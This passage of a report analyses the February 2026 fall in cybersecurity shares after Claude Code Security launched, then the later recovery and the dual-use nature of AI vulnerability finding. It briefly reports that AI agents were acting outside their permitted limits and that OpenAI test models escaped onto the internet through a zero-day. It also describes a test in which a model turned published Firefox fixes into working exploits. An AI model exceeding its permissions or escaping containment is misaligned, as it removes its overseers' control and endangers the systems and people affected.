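Investors reacted to Claude Code Security before most of the accuracy figures above existed. Anthropic announced it at 1 p.m. New York time on Friday 20 February, and cybersecurity shares began falling within minutes, according to Benzinga's *Cybersecurity Stocks Are Cratering On AI Threat* (2026). CrowdStrike was down 5.9% by 2:30 p.m., according to the market report *S&P 500 Rises 0.6% as CIEN, EXE, APP Lead Gains* (2026). The stock closed down 7.9% and lost another 9.8% on Monday 23 February.

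The table shows how far each share had fallen by the close of trading each day. The last row is the Global X Cybersecurity ETF, a fund that holds shares in many security companies, so its price is a rough measure of the sector.

| Company | What it mainly sells | Friday 20 February | Monday 23 February |
|---|---|---|---|
| CrowdStrike | Protection for laptops, servers and other devices in use | −7.9% | −9.8% |
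| Cloudflare | Defence of websites and networks against floods of traffic | −8.1% | about −9% |
| Okta | Login and identity management | −9.2% | about −6% |
| Zscaler | Secure connections between staff, applications and the internet | −5.5% | about −10% |
| SailPoint | Control over which employees can use which systems | −9.4% | about −9% |
| JFrog | Storage and checking of the components that go into software | about −25% | – |
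| Palo Alto Networks | Firewalls and a broad range of other security products | −1.5% | about −3% |
| Fortinet | Firewalls and network security | – | about −4% |
| SentinelOne | Protection for devices in use | – | about −4% |
| Datadog | Monitoring of software and cloud systems | – | −11.3% |
| Tenable | Scanning of installed systems for known vulnerabilities | – | about −12% |
| Global X Cybersecurity ETF | A fund of cybersecurity shares | −4.9% | −5.0% |

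CrowdStrike's falls are calculated from its closing prices of $422.14 on Thursday, $388.60 on Friday and $350.33 on Monday. Marketlog's *CrowdStrike Holdings Inc. (CRWD)* (2026) lists the Friday and Monday prices. CTech's *Cyber stocks plunge, but Anthropic’s security tool isn’t a killer app* gives most of the other Friday figures, and Stocktwits' *Why Did CRWD, OKTA, NET, PANW And Other Cyber Security Stocks Fall* gives Palo Alto's. The closing report *AI-disruption fears send major averages lower* (2026) gives Datadog's fall on Monday.

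The rounded Monday figures are less certain because they come from B2B News' *Cybersecurity stocks slump on AI fears* (2026), which doesn't specify whether they are closing figures. Its figure for CrowdStrike, "nearly 10 per cent", matches the close, so the others probably do too. A dash means that none of these reports gives a closing figure for that day.

The Global X Cybersecurity ETF closed on Friday at its lowest level since November 2023. On Monday it fell further, from $25.57 to $24.30, according to Investing.com's page *Global X Cybersecurity ETF (BUG)* (2026). CrowdStrike's shares fell 17% over the two days, which cut the total value of its roughly 253 million shares by about $18 billion.

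### Why published figures differ

Many news reports appeared while the market was still open, and their figures kept circulating after prices had moved. On Friday, Slashdot's *Cyber Stocks Slide As Anthropic Unveils 'Claude Code Security'* (2026) reported that CrowdStrike was down by as much as 6.5%, Okta by 5.7% and the Global X fund by 3.8%, but all three ended the day with larger losses.

On Monday the early figures were too large instead. Singh, reporting for Reuters, put the falls in CrowdStrike, Datadog and Zscaler at around 11%, and CSIS later repeated those figures. CrowdStrike had traded as low as $342.72, almost 12% down, before recovering slightly. Quinn, in *Claude's Security Plugin Sends Cyber Stocks Tumbling*, cited Reuters for a 5% fall in Palo Alto, but Reuters had given 3% for Palo Alto and 5% for SentinelOne.

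### What else was moving prices

Software shares had been falling for weeks before the launch. At the end of January, Anthropic released plug-ins that adapted Claude to particular kinds of office work, including legal work, and in early February shares in legal and software companies dropped sharply. Investors then sold shares in one industry after another. CTech mentions data analytics firms, as well as wealth managers, whose shares slid after start-ups introduced AI tools for tax planning. Choe (2026) reported in *AI displacement trade rocks stocks again* that the S&P 500, an index of 500 large US companies, fell 1.6% on 12 February as investors sold companies they expected to lose from AI.

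By 20 February a large fund of software shares had lost over 23% since the start of the year, according to Longport's *Anthropic releases Claude security tool, cybersecurity stocks plummet*. CrowdStrike began February at about $439 and had lost only about 4% by the eve of the launch, based on figures in Options Analysis Suite's *CRWD Options History* (2026).

Friday's other news mostly helped share prices. The US Supreme Court struck down many of President Trump's tariffs, and the S&P 500 closed up 0.7%. Software shares as a group fell only 1.3%, as *Stocks weather macro crosscurrents to finish the week higher* (2026) reported, so the heavy selling that day was fairly specific to cybersecurity.

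But two of the companies had other problems that week. Barclays cut its target price for CrowdStrike from $610 to $550 that Friday. CrowdStrike's shares fell 9.6% over the week, mostly on Friday. Palo Alto had published a weak quarterly report earlier in the week, and Stocktwits' *CRWD, PANW, ZS, Other Cybersecurity Stocks Fall Hard On New AI Scare* reported that its shares fell over 10% for the whole week. They fell only 1.5% on the day of the launch.

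Monday is much harder to interpret, because at least three other pieces of news were pushing prices down:

- **Tariffs.** Trump raised the global tariff he had announced on Friday from 10% to 15%, and the European Union was reported to be pausing approval of its trade deal with the US. The S&P 500 fell 1.0%.
- **The Citrini report.** Citrini Research, an investment research firm, published a hypothetical scenario in which AI progress leads to a recession in 2027, with US unemployment at 10% and the S&P 500 down 38% from its peak. Citrini did not present this as its main forecast. Newsquawk's *US Market Wrap* (2026) noted that the scenario singled out payments, software and private credit, and that all three sectors tumbled.
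- **IBM.** Anthropic said that Claude Code could help companies modernise programs written in COBOL, an old language that runs mainly on IBM machines. IBM fell 13%, its worst day since October 2000, according to The Edge Singapore.

The software fund lost 4.7% that day, so cybersecurity shares might have fallen on Monday even without Claude Code Security. American Express, which doesn't sell security software, fell 7.2%. But Akamai, one of the cybersecurity companies in the Global X fund, closed up more than 4% after a broker raised its target price, according to Barchart's *Stocks Finish Sharply Lower on Trade Uncertainty and AI Disruption Fears*.

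TheStreet Pro's *More Than Citrini, Beyond Cybersecurity and What to Do Now* argued that tariffs and Citrini could not fully explain the selling, which had begun on Friday in a rising market. That is a good reason to treat Friday's selling as better evidence of the launch's effect than the selling that followed.

### Taking out the market's move

Economists who study announcements try to remove the effect of the wider market by calculating an abnormal return. This is a share's actual return minus the return that the market's move would predict:

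abnormal return = actual return − (α + β × market return)

Here α is the share's usual daily gain or loss when the market is flat, and β is how strongly the share tends to move with the market. A share with a β of 1.5 typically rises 1.5% when the market rises 1%. Researchers normally estimate both numbers from a period before the announcement. The simplest version sets α to 0 and β to 1, which means subtracting the market's return from the share's.

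For CrowdStrike on Friday, using the S&P 500 as the market:

1. The share went from $422.14 to $388.60, a return of −7.9%.
2. The S&P 500 returned +0.7%, so the simple version predicts that CrowdStrike would also gain 0.7%.
3. The abnormal return is −7.9% − 0.7% = −8.6%.

The same calculation for Monday gives −9.8% − (−1.0%) = −8.8%. Subtracting the market's move removes nearly all of the difference between CrowdStrike's Friday and Monday falls, although Monday's raw fall was clearly larger. Using a β of 1.5 would change the results little, giving abnormal returns of −9.0% on Friday and −8.3% on Monday.

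The choice of benchmark matters much more. CrowdStrike's abnormal return was −6.6% on Friday and −5.1% on Monday when measured against the software fund instead of the S&P 500. This comparison removes some of the effect of the general fear about AI and software, which was strong on Monday. It probably removes too much, because the software fund holds cybersecurity shares, so the benchmark includes part of the launch's effect.

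An 8% fall was also unusual for CrowdStrike, though not extraordinary. V-Lab's *Crowdstrike Holdings Inc Asy. Power MEM Volatility Analysis* (2026), a forecast from New York University, predicted annual volatility of about 55% for the day before the launch. Dividing by the square root of 252, the approximate number of trading days in a year, gives a typical daily move of about 3.5%. Friday's fall was 2.3 times that. Individual shares move this much from time to time for many reasons, but it is rarer for many in one sector to do so on the same afternoon while the market is rising.

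### Why the timing is not proof

An abnormal return measures how a share moved on a given day but doesn't identify the cause, and the launch is only one possible cause. CrowdStrike's −8.6% on 20 February includes any effect of the Barclays cut, which the calculation can't separate from the effect of the launch.

There is still strong evidence that the launch was the main cause of Friday's fall. The selling started within minutes of the announcement and hit companies that had no other obvious news in common. JFrog, one of the few companies in the table whose products do work close to code scanning, lost a quarter of its value, far more than any other. That would be hard to explain if the Barclays note on CrowdStrike had been the cause.

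Investors were already nervous. In early February they had learned to sell shares in whichever industry Anthropic entered next, and some may have sold on Friday because they expected others to, whatever they thought of the product. If so, the launch set off the fall, but the same announcement might have moved prices much less in a calmer month.

The figures support, at most, the claim that the launch contributed to Monday's fall. Some investors presumably read about Claude Code Security over the weekend and sold when the market opened. Others were selling software because of Citrini, or shares in general because of tariffs. Attributing the full two-day fall of 17% to Claude Code Security would almost certainly overstate its effect.

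### The rebound, and a second fall in March

SecurityWeek's *Claude’s New AI Vulnerability Scanner Sends Cybersecurity Shares Plunging* reported that some shares began to recover on Tuesday 24 February, while others stayed down. Benzinga put Zscaler's loss since the announcement at 11% and Okta's at 13%. Both had been down about 15% at Monday's close, based on the figures in the table. CrowdStrike closed at $350.25, down eight cents from the day before.

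The Global X fund gained 2.5% on Wednesday. By 6 March it had reached $26.76, according to AlphaQuery's *Global X Cybersecurity ETF (BUG)* (2026). That was within 1% of its close on the day before the launch, which must have been about $26.89, working back from Friday's price and percentage fall. The sector as a whole had therefore made up nearly all of its loss in two weeks. CrowdStrike took longer, ending February at $368.42, still 13% below its price before the launch.

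Cybersecurity shares fell again on 27 March after a data leak revealed that Anthropic was testing Claude Mythos, the model it announced eleven days later. Nath (2026), in *Cybersecurity stocks fall up to 6%*, reported that another cybersecurity fund, run by iShares, lost 4.5%, while CrowdStrike, Palo Alto and Zscaler each dropped about 6%. Tenable was down 8.3% during trading, according to ShareCompare (2026).

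This fall is weaker evidence of an Anthropic effect than the one on 20 February, because the whole market was dropping. StockStory's *CrowdStrike, Zscaler, and SentinelOne Shares Plummet* (2026) attributed the wider decline to geopolitical uncertainty. The abnormal returns must have been smaller than the raw 6%.

In June, CrowdStrike's lowest share price of the previous 52 weeks was still the $342.72 it had reached on 23 February, according to MarketBeat's *Buy CrowdStrike Before the Stock Split* (2026). The Global X fund, however, did fall below its low from the days after the launch, trading at $23.15 at some point after February, most likely in the spring.

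### From May to December

CrowdStrike split its shares four for one in the summer, giving shareholders three extra shares for each one they owned, so each share was worth a quarter as much. Its close of $422.14 on 19 February is equivalent to $105.54 after the split. Without this adjustment, a price of $217 in December would make it seem that the shares had halved since February.

| Date | CrowdStrike, adjusted for the split | Change since 19 February |
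|---|---|---|
| 19 February | $105.54 | – |
| 23 February | $87.58 | −17% |
| 27 February | $92.11 | −13% |
| 15 May | $148.52 | +41% |
| 29 September | $262.74 | +149% |
| About 1 December | $217 | +106% |

The Global X fund rose later and by less. Trendlyne's *Global X Funds* (2026) lists it at $27.63 on 4 May, only 3% above its level before the launch. Investing.com's *Global X Cybersecurity ETF (BUG)* (2026) lists it at $43.00 in early August, about 60% above its level on 19 February.

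By the autumn, a few large cybersecurity companies had gained far more than the rest of the sector. Moadel (2026), in *CrowdStrike Is Up 124% in 2026, Fortinet Is Up 142%*, compared gains from the start of the year to 12 October. Palo Alto was up 118%, while First Trust's cybersecurity fund was up 52% and a fund that tracks the technology-heavy Nasdaq 100 was up 21%. An investor who bought the whole sector after the February fall would have done well, but would have gained much less than one who bought CrowdStrike.

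By September, Anthropic's news had started to push cybersecurity shares up. *7 Cybersecurity Stocks Riding the AI Security Boom* (Castellano, 2026) reports that the shares surged that month because Anthropic and OpenAI warned that AI agents were acting outside their permitted limits. CrowdStrike rose from about $213 on 8 September to a record close of $262.74 on 29 September, nearly triple its February low according to *CrowdStrike at $262.74* (24/7 Wall St., 2026).

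The price then slipped. On 23 November CrowdStrike published strong results and agreed to buy Zscaler for about $43.9 billion, all in its own shares. Zscaler's shareholders are to receive 1.135 CrowdStrike shares for each of theirs, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *CrowdStrike's Record Q3 Overshadowed by $43.9B Zscaler Deal* (2026). At CrowdStrike's share price of $217, quoted in *CrowdStrike meldet starkes Quartal* (2026) at the start of December, the offer values a Zscaler share at about $246. Zscaler's price now depends largely on CrowdStrike's and on whether the deal goes through, so it is no longer a good measure of how investors rate Zscaler's own business.

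On 3 December the German financial site Finanzen.net reported in *NSA schlägt Alarm* (2026) that CrowdStrike and Palo Alto had both more than doubled since the start of the year. To have done so, CrowdStrike had to be trading above roughly $234, so either its shares had risen again within days or the $217 price was already slightly out of date. Either way, CrowdStrike's shares were worth about twice as much as on the eve of the launch.

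Finanzen.net attributed the continuing rise to new warnings from the US National Security Agency and to progress with Claude. In February, commentators had attributed the same shares' fall to progress with Claude.

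## Whether the fall was justified

CrowdStrike's shares roughly doubled between February and December, but that doesn't prove that the people who sold in February were wrong. A reasonable bet can lose, and they had only the information available that afternoon. Selling made sense to the extent that these statements looked likely:

1. Claude Code Security works well enough for companies to rely on it.
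2. Companies that adopt it will stop paying for something else.
3. The companies whose shares fell depend on that revenue.
4. The launch was a sign that AI developers would soon sell rival products in those companies' own markets.

Statements 1 to 3 together form one argument for selling. Statement 4 is a separate argument, which could justify selling CrowdStrike shares even if CrowdStrike never lost a customer to Claude Code Security.

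### What the tool could replace

Investors had limited evidence in February that the tool worked, because Anthropic reported finding 500 flaws in open-source software without giving a false-positive rate. VentureBeat asked Anthropic what the rate was before and after the tool checked its own findings, but its article gives no figure. Reviewers have since confirmed most of the findings they checked from Anthropic's later scanners, so anyone who bet that the tool would work was largely right about precision.

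A scanner that works could take sales from other scanners. CSIS expected the most direct effect to be on SAST, dependency scanning and application security posture management (software that gathers and ranks findings from several scanners). It said the core businesses of Veracode, Checkmarx, Snyk and Black Duck could suffer severely.

The research firm Forrester made the best case that customers would switch. In *Claude Code Security Causes A SaaS-pocalypse In Cybersecurity*, it said that some large companies pay six-figure sums for rule-based scanning and have less reason to renew those contracts if their existing Claude subscription includes a scanner that is good enough. Forrester expected finance chiefs to notice this before security chiefs. It compared the launch to Microsoft's decision to include Defender for Endpoint, which protects laptops and servers, in its enterprise licences.

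Customers of the hosted Claude Security product pay for the tokens each scan uses, so it is less of a free extra than this argument implies. Forrester also didn't expect AI to replace rule-based scanners outright. The companies that make these scanners had already begun to focus on helping customers decide which flaws matter and which fixes are safe to merge, and customers still need that help when a model finds the flaws. A customer might well keep its old scanner but demand a lower price, which would still hurt the seller.

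Anthropic could therefore plausibly take revenue from code-scanning companies. But venture capital or private-equity investors owned all four companies CSIS named, and none was publicly traded in February. Anyone who wanted to bet against code scanning on the stock market had to sell shares in companies that mostly did something else.

### What the fallen companies sell

Even if Claude found every flaw in the online shop's code and the shop fixed them all, an attacker could still steal customers' data or shut down the website in other ways. The shop would need other products to prevent that.

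| Type of product | What it could do for the shop | Companies whose shares fell |
|---|---|---|
| Code scanning before release | Find the order page's missing ownership check | JFrog and GitLab, for part of their business |
| Runtime security | Stop malicious software on a warehouse laptop | CrowdStrike, SentinelOne |
| Identity management | Block someone who logs in with a stolen staff password | Okta, SailPoint |
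| Network security | Absorb a flood of traffic, or limit what each employee's computer can connect to | Cloudflare, Zscaler, Fortinet, Palo Alto Networks |
| Cloud security | Warn that a backup of the orders database is open to the public | Palo Alto Networks, for part of its business |

Most of these companies sell more than one type of product, so the table shows only their main exposure. GitLab, which hosts code and includes security scanning in its platform, is one of the few listed companies with a directly competing product. Forrester calculated that GitLab's shares fell 8.7% between the opening and close of trading on launch day, slightly more than Okta's.

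Datadog and Tenable don't fit the table neatly. Tenable's scanner looks for vulnerabilities that are already public, so a tool that finds new ones gives it more to look for once they are published. Investors could still reasonably worry that an AI developer could copy Tenable's scanner more easily than CrowdStrike's network of protected devices.

The other products matter even if AI makes code much safer. Merritt Baer, chief security officer at the AI security company Enkrypt AI, told VentureBeat that most intrusions come from misconfigurations rather than zero-days. CSIS likewise said that identity and cloud security breaches can happen however good the source code is. It concluded that CrowdStrike, Palo Alto Networks, Fortinet, Zscaler and SentinelOne faced no additional exposure from the tool.

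The argument that the fall was unjustified is convincing if it is limited to the product Anthropic released in February. Claude Code Security did nothing to stop an attack in progress, so CrowdStrike's customers couldn't have cancelled their contracts and used it instead. Most of the companies whose shares fell therefore didn't depend on the revenue it threatened.

### JFrog, the hard case

JFrog's shares fell the most, and its case is harder to judge because security scanning is part of what it sells. Its best-known product, Artifactory, stores the ready-made components that developers assemble into software, including copies of components from public sources. JFrog also checks these components for vulnerabilities.

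Forrester considered JFrog's fall the clearest signal of the day, arguing that AI agents directly threatened JFrog's specialised controls over where software comes from. However, Claude Code Security reads source code, while JFrog mostly handles components that are already built. Glenn Weinstein, chief executive of Cloudsmith, which also manages such components, told SecurityWeek that most of the code companies run comes from third parties already built. Claude might repair the shop's order page, but someone would still have to check the database library the shop had downloaded.

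The size of the fall is also hard to explain by scanning alone. To justify a 25% loss, scanning would have to make up at least a quarter of JFrog's value and become worthless, or make up a larger share and lose part of that value. The company's revenue grew 25.2% in its latest quarter, according to MEXC's *JFrog (FROG) Stock Drops 20% After Anthropic’s Claude Code Security Launch* (2026). The broker Raymond James called the fall "excessive" and still rated the shares likely to beat the market.

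JFrog's shares had also been weak before the launch. Globes' *JFrog tumbles 25% after launch of Claude Code Security* (2026) put the loss since the start of the year at 39.6%, so they were already down about 20% the day before. Some of Friday's sellers may have been giving up on a falling share rather than estimating how Claude would affect JFrog's scanning business.

By 22 July JFrog's share price was $79.68, more than twice its close on launch day, according to TIKR's *JFrog Stock Fell 8% in a Day*. The 8% fall was a reaction to a security disclosure by OpenAI, not to competition from AI. Models OpenAI was testing had escaped onto the internet through a zero-day in another company's software, which did the same kind of job as JFrog's Artifactory. OpenAI didn't name the company, but a Raymond James analyst suggested it could be JFrog, which has said its customers include leading AI developers.

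JFrog has also released a plugin that lets Claude Code users check components for security and licensing problems. *JFrog stock rises after launching Claude Code plugin* reports that the company was managing over 18 billion stored items, up 136% in a year. AI programmers produce more software, which means more components to store. JFrog may have lost some scanning business and gained more storage business, but its share price doesn't measure the two effects separately.

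### The people who called the fall excessive

Barclays told clients that the fall "seems incongruent", Asianet Newsable reported. Its analyst considered Claude Code Security a developer tool and didn't think it competed with any company they covered, including CrowdStrike, Cloudflare, SailPoint and Palo Alto Networks. The argument is sound, but Barclays wasn't a neutral observer. Even after it cut its target price for CrowdStrike that day, the target was far above the market price.

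CSIS argued that investors had confused checking code before release with defending software in use. It also treated the rebound over the following days as evidence that investors had overreacted. The difference between the two kinds of product is much better evidence of an overreaction than the rebound, since shares can recover for unrelated reasons.

CrowdStrike's chief executive, George Kurtz, responded by asking Claude whether the new tool was meant to replace his company's products, and the answer was no. A model's answer is weak evidence of what Anthropic plans to sell. Kurtz also argued, more convincingly, that "AI doesn't eliminate the need for security. It increases it." Companies that use AI have more software to protect, and attackers can use AI too.

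Kurtz had an obvious interest in saying so, as did Nikesh Arora, chief executive of Palo Alto Networks. Days before the launch, Arora had said he was "confused" about why the market saw AI as a threat to cybersecurity. Rapid7, another security vendor, distinguished scanning code from triaging alerts and investigating attacks, the tasks its own AI performs.

CTech had less at stake and came to the same conclusion. It compared Claude Code Security to a home smoke detector, which doesn't remove the need for a fire department. It also warned that its judgement held only at the time of writing, because a product that does threaten the incumbents could appear within weeks.

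### How a small product can change a large valuation

Most of these arguments concern what Claude Code Security could do in February. A share price reflects the profits investors expect over many years, so investors can rationally sell CrowdStrike shares without expecting the company to lose any customers this year. They only have to think that future competition will be tougher than they had assumed.

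A standard formula for valuing a steadily growing company shows how sensitive prices are to this:

value = C ÷ (r − g)

Here C is the cash the company will produce for shareholders next year, r is the annual return they require, and g is the rate at which the cash will grow from then on. Take a company that will produce $1 billion next year, with a required return of 10%:

1. If investors expect growth of 5% a year, the company is worth $1 billion ÷ (0.10 − 0.05) = $20 billion.
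2. If they now expect 4.5%, it is worth $1 billion ÷ (0.10 − 0.045) = $18.2 billion.

The value falls by 9%, although next year's cash is unchanged and expected growth has dropped by only half a percentage point. The formula assumes that growth stays constant forever, which is unrealistic for a young company. But if cash instead grows by 20% a year for ten years and by 4% a year after that, lowering the 20% to 18.5% cuts the value by about 11%, with the same required return.

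Falls of 8% or 9% in CrowdStrike and Okta were therefore not absurd in themselves, but it is difficult to say whether Friday's announcement contained enough news to justify the change in expectations. For example, suppose investors think AI developers may eventually enter CrowdStrike's market and halve the company's value. An 8% fall would be right if the announcement raised the probability of this from 10% to about 25%, which is a big increase to base on a limited preview of a code scanner.

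Forrester offered some support for the view that the fall was justified. It predicted that the companies now entering code security would go on to automate the detection and triage of attacks, which is much closer to CrowdStrike's business. Anthropic's recent move into legal work had also shown investors how quickly it could enter a new market.

However, Forrester thought Anthropic wanted companies to trust the code Claude wrote so that more of them would use Claude Code, and wasn't trying to dominate even the market for code security. A company that wants its code to be trusted has a good reason to scan code, but much less reason to build a service that monitors laptops around the clock.

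The comparison with Microsoft also weakens the case against CrowdStrike. Microsoft had already included a direct competitor to CrowdStrike's main product in licences that many companies buy anyway. CrowdStrike's shares still rose nearly 250% in the three years before the launch of Claude Code Security, according to CTech. Microsoft's bundling may have cost CrowdStrike some sales, but it did not stop the company growing.

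### How new the product was

A share price should change only when investors learn something. Several companies already offered AI tools for finding or fixing flaws in code:

- **GitHub** added Copilot Autofix in August 2024. A language model suggests fixes for CodeQL's alerts, so it can't fix a flaw that CodeQL misses.
- **Google** announced CodeMender in October 2025. It combines Google's Gemini models with conventional program analysis to find and repair flaws. SecurityWeek reports that Google has since begun offering a new model first to vetted defenders, through a programme called Fairwind.
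- **OpenAI** announced Aardvark, an agent that examines a project's code and the changes to it, in the same month. It widened access in March 2026 and renamed the product Codex Security.

Anthropic already had a tool called Claude Code Security Reviewer, which examined pull requests, and had already announced the 500 flaws it had found. The start-up AISLE had used AI to find all 12 zero-days announced in the January 2026 security update for OpenSSL, an encryption library used across the internet. An investor following the field closely would have learned little on 20 February about what AI could do.

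Anthropic offered the scanner to customers in a new way. Forrester considered the release more consequential than Google's or OpenAI's because it put the scanner into a subscription that companies already had. VentureBeat interviewed more than 40 heads of security, and many said they hadn't expected this capability so early in 2026. If the people who buy security products were surprised, investors could reasonably have been surprised too.

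Old news can also justify a fall if investors had overlooked it, but that argument applies mostly to code scanning, where the older tools already competed. Google had an AI tool for finding and fixing flaws and still agreed to pay $32 billion for the cloud security company Wiz, which suggests that such tools were no substitute for the rest of the industry. An 8% or 9% fall in one day therefore looks too large for the runtime and identity companies, though a smaller one would have been defensible.

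### What happened to the threatened companies

Events that spring gave reason to doubt that Anthropic was about to become a serious competitor to CrowdStrike. On 30 April Anthropic announced that six security businesses were building Claude Opus 4.7 into their products: CrowdStrike, Palo Alto Networks, SentinelOne, Microsoft, TrendAI and Wiz. Consultancies such as Accenture and Deloitte were helping customers install security systems that used Claude.

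These partnerships let Anthropic earn money from runtime and cloud security without building its own products, which is evidence that it would not quickly replace its partners. Anthropic could still compete with them later, since a supplier can see what sells and make its own version. The partnerships may also give no partner much advantage over the others, because all six can use the same model.

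CTech's warning about a more threatening product came true less than seven weeks after the February launch, when Anthropic announced the far more capable Claude Mythos Preview. Yet when CrowdStrike (2026) reported its results for February to April, Kurtz called the quarter "the Mythos moment" and presented the model as a source of demand for his company's products.

The quarter's figures supported him, at least in the short term. CrowdStrike added a net $256 million of annual recurring revenue, 32% more than in the same quarter of 2025. Annual recurring revenue is the yearly value of current subscriptions, so the net amount added shows whether new sales outweigh cancellations. CrowdStrike also raised its forecast for the year, then raised it again in August.

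The most recent results from three of the fallen companies were also better than analysts had expected:

| Company and date of results | Quarterly revenue | Analysts' estimate | Annual recurring revenue | Forecast for the financial year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CrowdStrike, 23 November | $1.58 billion, up 28% | $1.53 billion | $6.26 billion, up 27% | Net new recurring revenue to grow 45%, raised by 10.6 percentage points |
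| Palo Alto Networks, 18 November | $3.44 billion, up 39% | $3.31 billion | $9.73 billion for its newer products, up 66% | Revenue of $14.52–14.57 billion, raised from $14.1–14.2 billion |
| SentinelOne, 3 December | $315 million | $310 million | $1.28 billion, up 21% | Revenue of $1.209 billion, also raised |

CrowdStrike's revenue and forecast come from secwatch.observer's *CrowdStrike to acquire Zscaler for $43.9B in all-stock deal* (2026), an automatic summary of a company filing. secwatch.observer's *Palo Alto Networks Q1 FY27 revenue $3.44B (+39%), raises FY27 guide* (2026) gives the equivalent figures for Palo Alto. 24/7 Wall St.'s *SentinelOne Q3 2027* (2026) covers SentinelOne, which grew more slowly than CrowdStrike and still made a net loss of about $41 million.

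Palo Alto's growth is less impressive than it looks because the company has bought other businesses, including the identity company CyberArk, as 24/7 Wall St.'s *Palo Alto Networks Q1 2027* (2026) notes. Growth in its separate product lines is a better guide. In the financial year that ended in the summer, its largest line, network and AI security, grew 17%, according to the Chinese financial site 金融界's *Palo Alto(PANW.US)Q4电话会* (2026). Cortex grew 25%, and Idira grew 21% on a pro forma basis, which usually means counting an acquired business in both years. All three rates were healthy but well below 39%.

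Some of CrowdStrike's improvement also began before the launch. 24/7 Wall St. reports that growth in the company's recurring revenue had accelerated for five quarters in a row, so the trend began in the autumn of 2025. Claude Code Security therefore can't have started it, though AI may have strengthened it.

#### Why better code scanning might help the other sellers

The companies attribute their sales to the extra work AI has created for them. In MarketWatch's *Palo Alto Networks' stock gets a fresh AI-fueled boost from earnings* (2026), Arora says that so many vulnerabilities are coming to light each day that it's "impossible for enterprises to patch them". A company that can't patch a flaw immediately has more reason to pay for a product that blocks attacks on that flaw. If this is right, code scanners and runtime security are complements, so better scanning can increase demand for CrowdStrike's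 products.

AI agents are another source of demand. Palo Alto attributed part of its strong quarter to sales of security for AI, according to *5 Takeaways On Palo Alto Networks’ $4.5B Acquisition Deal, AI Growth* (Alspach, 2026). CrowdStrike gave a similar reason for agreeing to buy Zscaler. CrowdStrike's software watches what an agent does on a device, while Zscaler's controls what the agent can reach over the network, according to *CrowdStrike agrees to buy Zscaler for $43.9 billion in network security expansion* (Otto, 2026).

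Both explanations come from companies with products to sell, but higher revenue and repeatedly raised forecasts are harder to dismiss than Kurtz's remarks in February. They are strong evidence against the prediction that AI developers would quickly take these companies' customers, but much weaker evidence against a slow loss of business over the next decade. Three quarters of results are too few to reveal a half-point drop in long-term growth, particularly when fear of AI attacks was pushing sales up.

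### Sales of rule-based scanners

CrowdStrike's and Palo Alto's results are almost no help in judging whether Claude Security has taken customers from Snyk or Veracode. Those two companies are private and don't have to publish quarterly results, so outsiders can't easily tell whether their scanner sales have fallen. JFrog's recovery is weak evidence about scanner sales because so much of its business is storage.

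Forrester found other companies besides Semgrep adding language models to their scanners in February. These sellers evidently think customers want AI scanning, although that doesn't mean customers are abandoning the older kind.

Anthropic's figures don't settle the matter either. Thousands of organisations have used Claude Security, but that count doesn't distinguish a company that cancelled its Snyk contract from one that runs both scanners.

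## How the same ability serves defenders and attackers

CrowdStrike's chief executive argued in February that attackers can use AI too. The skill they need is largely the one Claude Security offers defenders. An ability is dual use if it can serve both defence and attack, depending on the user's purpose and permission. Anthropic considers all security capabilities dual use in some circumstances, but thinks some help attackers far more than defenders.

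The order page illustrates three steps that people often run together:

1. **Finding a flaw.** Someone notices that the page doesn't check who owns an order.
2. **Proving that it can be exploited.** A tester creates two customer accounts, logs in as one and requests the other's order.
3. **Using it against someone.** A thief downloads strangers' orders.

The first two steps are the same whether the person wants to fix the page or steal from it. Claude Security does the first and part of the second. Its verifiers check the code for evidence that an attacker could reach the flaw, and each finding describes how the attack would work. The scanner doesn't attack live systems, and CSIS noted that the tool cannot easily determine whether an attack would succeed on one.

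How much work it takes to exploit a flaw after finding it depends on the flaw. Anyone who read the finding about the order page could carry out the attack by changing a number in a link. A memory flaw in a web browser can take far more work to exploit, because the attacker must also get past the browser's other protections.

### Anthropic's case for early access

Anthropic argued at the launch that defenders who moved quickly could get to weaknesses before attackers did. In August it described Project Glasswing similarly, as giving defenders "a window of time" before comparable models went on general sale or reached malicious actors.

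This argument holds only if a codebase contains a limited number of flaws, defenders can scan it before attackers do, and a fixed flaw is useless to an attacker.

Code that never changes has a finite number of flaws, but nobody knows when they have all been found, as Mozilla learned when a stronger model searched Firefox again. Most code also keeps changing. CSIS points out that AI speeds up the writing and release of software, which gives defenders more code to protect. Defenders have to keep scanning to stay ahead.

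Whether defenders can scan first depends on who can read the code. The online shop keeps its own code in a private repository, so it has a head start. Open-source maintainers don't, because attackers can read their code as soon as they publish it.

Finding a flaw in such code no longer takes much skill. *I've never hunted for a software vulnerability before* (Otto, 2026) describes how Otto, a reporter with no coding experience, used two free AI models to find a critical flaw in a plugin used by more than 40,000 WordPress sites. It took him six hours. He reported the flaw, but someone else could have kept it secret and exploited it.

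AI agents can find a flaw from just a hint. *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline* (Schneier, 2026) quotes a developer whose agents found one before the public patch was available, after he told them roughly what it was about. This is a problem for coordinated disclosure, in which the finder tells maintainers about a vulnerability privately and gives them time to fix it before publication. The practice relies on outsiders who hear only a rumour taking longer to find the flaw than the maintainers take to fix it.

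The last premise, that a fixed flaw is useless, holds only for copies of the program that have the fix. If the shop puts a repaired order page on its server, the flaw is gone for every customer at once. But a browser or a database library runs on many machines, and each one stays vulnerable until its owner installs the update. Meanwhile, the published fix shows attackers where the flaw was.

*AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) describes a test by the research group Epoch AI. The team gave GLM 5.3, a Chinese model that anyone can download, the fixes Mozilla had published but not yet delivered to Firefox users. The model produced a working exploit for each of the six Firefox versions released between 17 September and 26 October. Each exploit took at most 48 hours and cost about $1,000 in computing, although the team had spent over $100,000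 on preparing the experiment and on earlier tests.

The attacks on the most recent versions of Firefox also relied on a second, unpublished flaw, which Mozilla fixed after the team reported it. Similar attempts on Google Chrome failed despite about $100,000 of computing. Ament and colleagues don't regard this as strong evidence that Chrome is safe from better prompts or stronger models. They recommend that developers keep fixes private until they are ready to release them, and then release them faster. Firefox and Chrome already ship updates every week.

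Many organisations take much longer than a week to install an update. *Exploited Flaws Typically Take Three Months to Patch, Moody's Finds* (Poireault, 2026) reports a median of 87 days for flaws that attackers were known to be using.

Anthropic's argument is therefore strongest for private code that a company runs on its own servers. Much of the code that customers scan with Claude Security is probably of this kind, since the product's terms limit customers to their own codebases. The argument is much weaker for open-source components and for any program that other people have to update.

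### Attacks are starting sooner

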